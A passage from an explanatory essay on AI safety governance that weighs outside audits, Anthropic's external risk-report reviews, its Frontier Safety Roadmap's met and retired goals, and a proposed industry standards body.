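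Outside audits can compare what a company does with what it promised. Even a simple comparison seems worthwhile, since Anthropic's own review in 2024 found four lapses, including the late tests. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. It could confirm that the right people approved the insider change without assessing whether the change was wise.

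Version 3.4 provides for a deeper review of the risk reports, in which independent experts with no financial interest in Anthropic receive a nearly complete copy and publish their assessment. The review is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's reported finding about AI research in November appears to meet the first condition. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. These reviews could detect a measure that the company's procedures had allowed to be shelved, as could the audits due to start in Illinois in 2028. Neither the reviews nor the audits have a long enough record to show how often they would.

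### Anthropic's graded roadmap

Anthropic's (2026) *Frontier Safety Roadmap* combines several of these remedies. It lists safety goals with target dates, records every change and archives the old versions. Anthropic calls it a "forcing function", meaning that a public deadline helps staff get time and resources from other parts of the company. Anthropic cites the ASL-3 protections as an earlier success of this approach.

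The results so far are mixed. Anthropic finished its automated red-teaming system almost three months early, but completed the inventory for the secure research environment only after moving the deadline. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Working on a difficult measure apparently changed Anthropic's view of what was feasible, which is a good reason to start such work early.

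The goal of checking that training and behaviour match Claude's constitution shows the roadmap's limits. It was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it on 19 October. The company had completed much of it, but admitted that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. The goal also included the discontinued check of training data. Anthropic has promised to try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot achieve them. Readers can see the shortfall only because the company reported it, which counts in the roadmap's favour, but Anthropic also sets the goals, grades them and decides when to retire them.

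thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the roadmap contains "public goals" and not commitments. That is accurate, and Anthropic says so itself. The weaker status has one advantage, which is that a company can set ambitious targets without breaking a promise whenever research proves harder than expected. It is a poor substitute for a requirement that a safeguard must exist before a dangerous model does. An outside grader would improve the roadmap considerably, especially for judgements such as "broadly achieved".

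### A shared standards body

These remedies do little about competition. A company can budget, drill and report conscientiously and still decide that being the only one to apply its safety measures would put it at too great a disadvantage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. If all three accepted the same minimum measures, each would have less reason to fear that the other two would gain by dropping them, and OpenAI would be less likely to need its adjustment clause.

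The evidence that such a body would help is indirect. In the study of White House commitments, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. But more careful or better-resourced companies may have been more likely to join. Meta was a member and still scored zero on protecting model weights, so membership did not guarantee even public evidence of a basic safeguard.

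The new body would also leave out Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers unless they joined, and its founders would be writing rules for themselves. Competition law may limit what they can agree on, particularly about delaying products. thezvi argues that the competition-law problem disappears if companies are responding to a law or a lawsuit, which is a reason for governments to back the standard. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments tailored to what each company does, followed by a public progress report after, for example, six months. For standby measures, the report could give the date of the last successful test, and the commitments could require notice before a member withdraws a safeguard.
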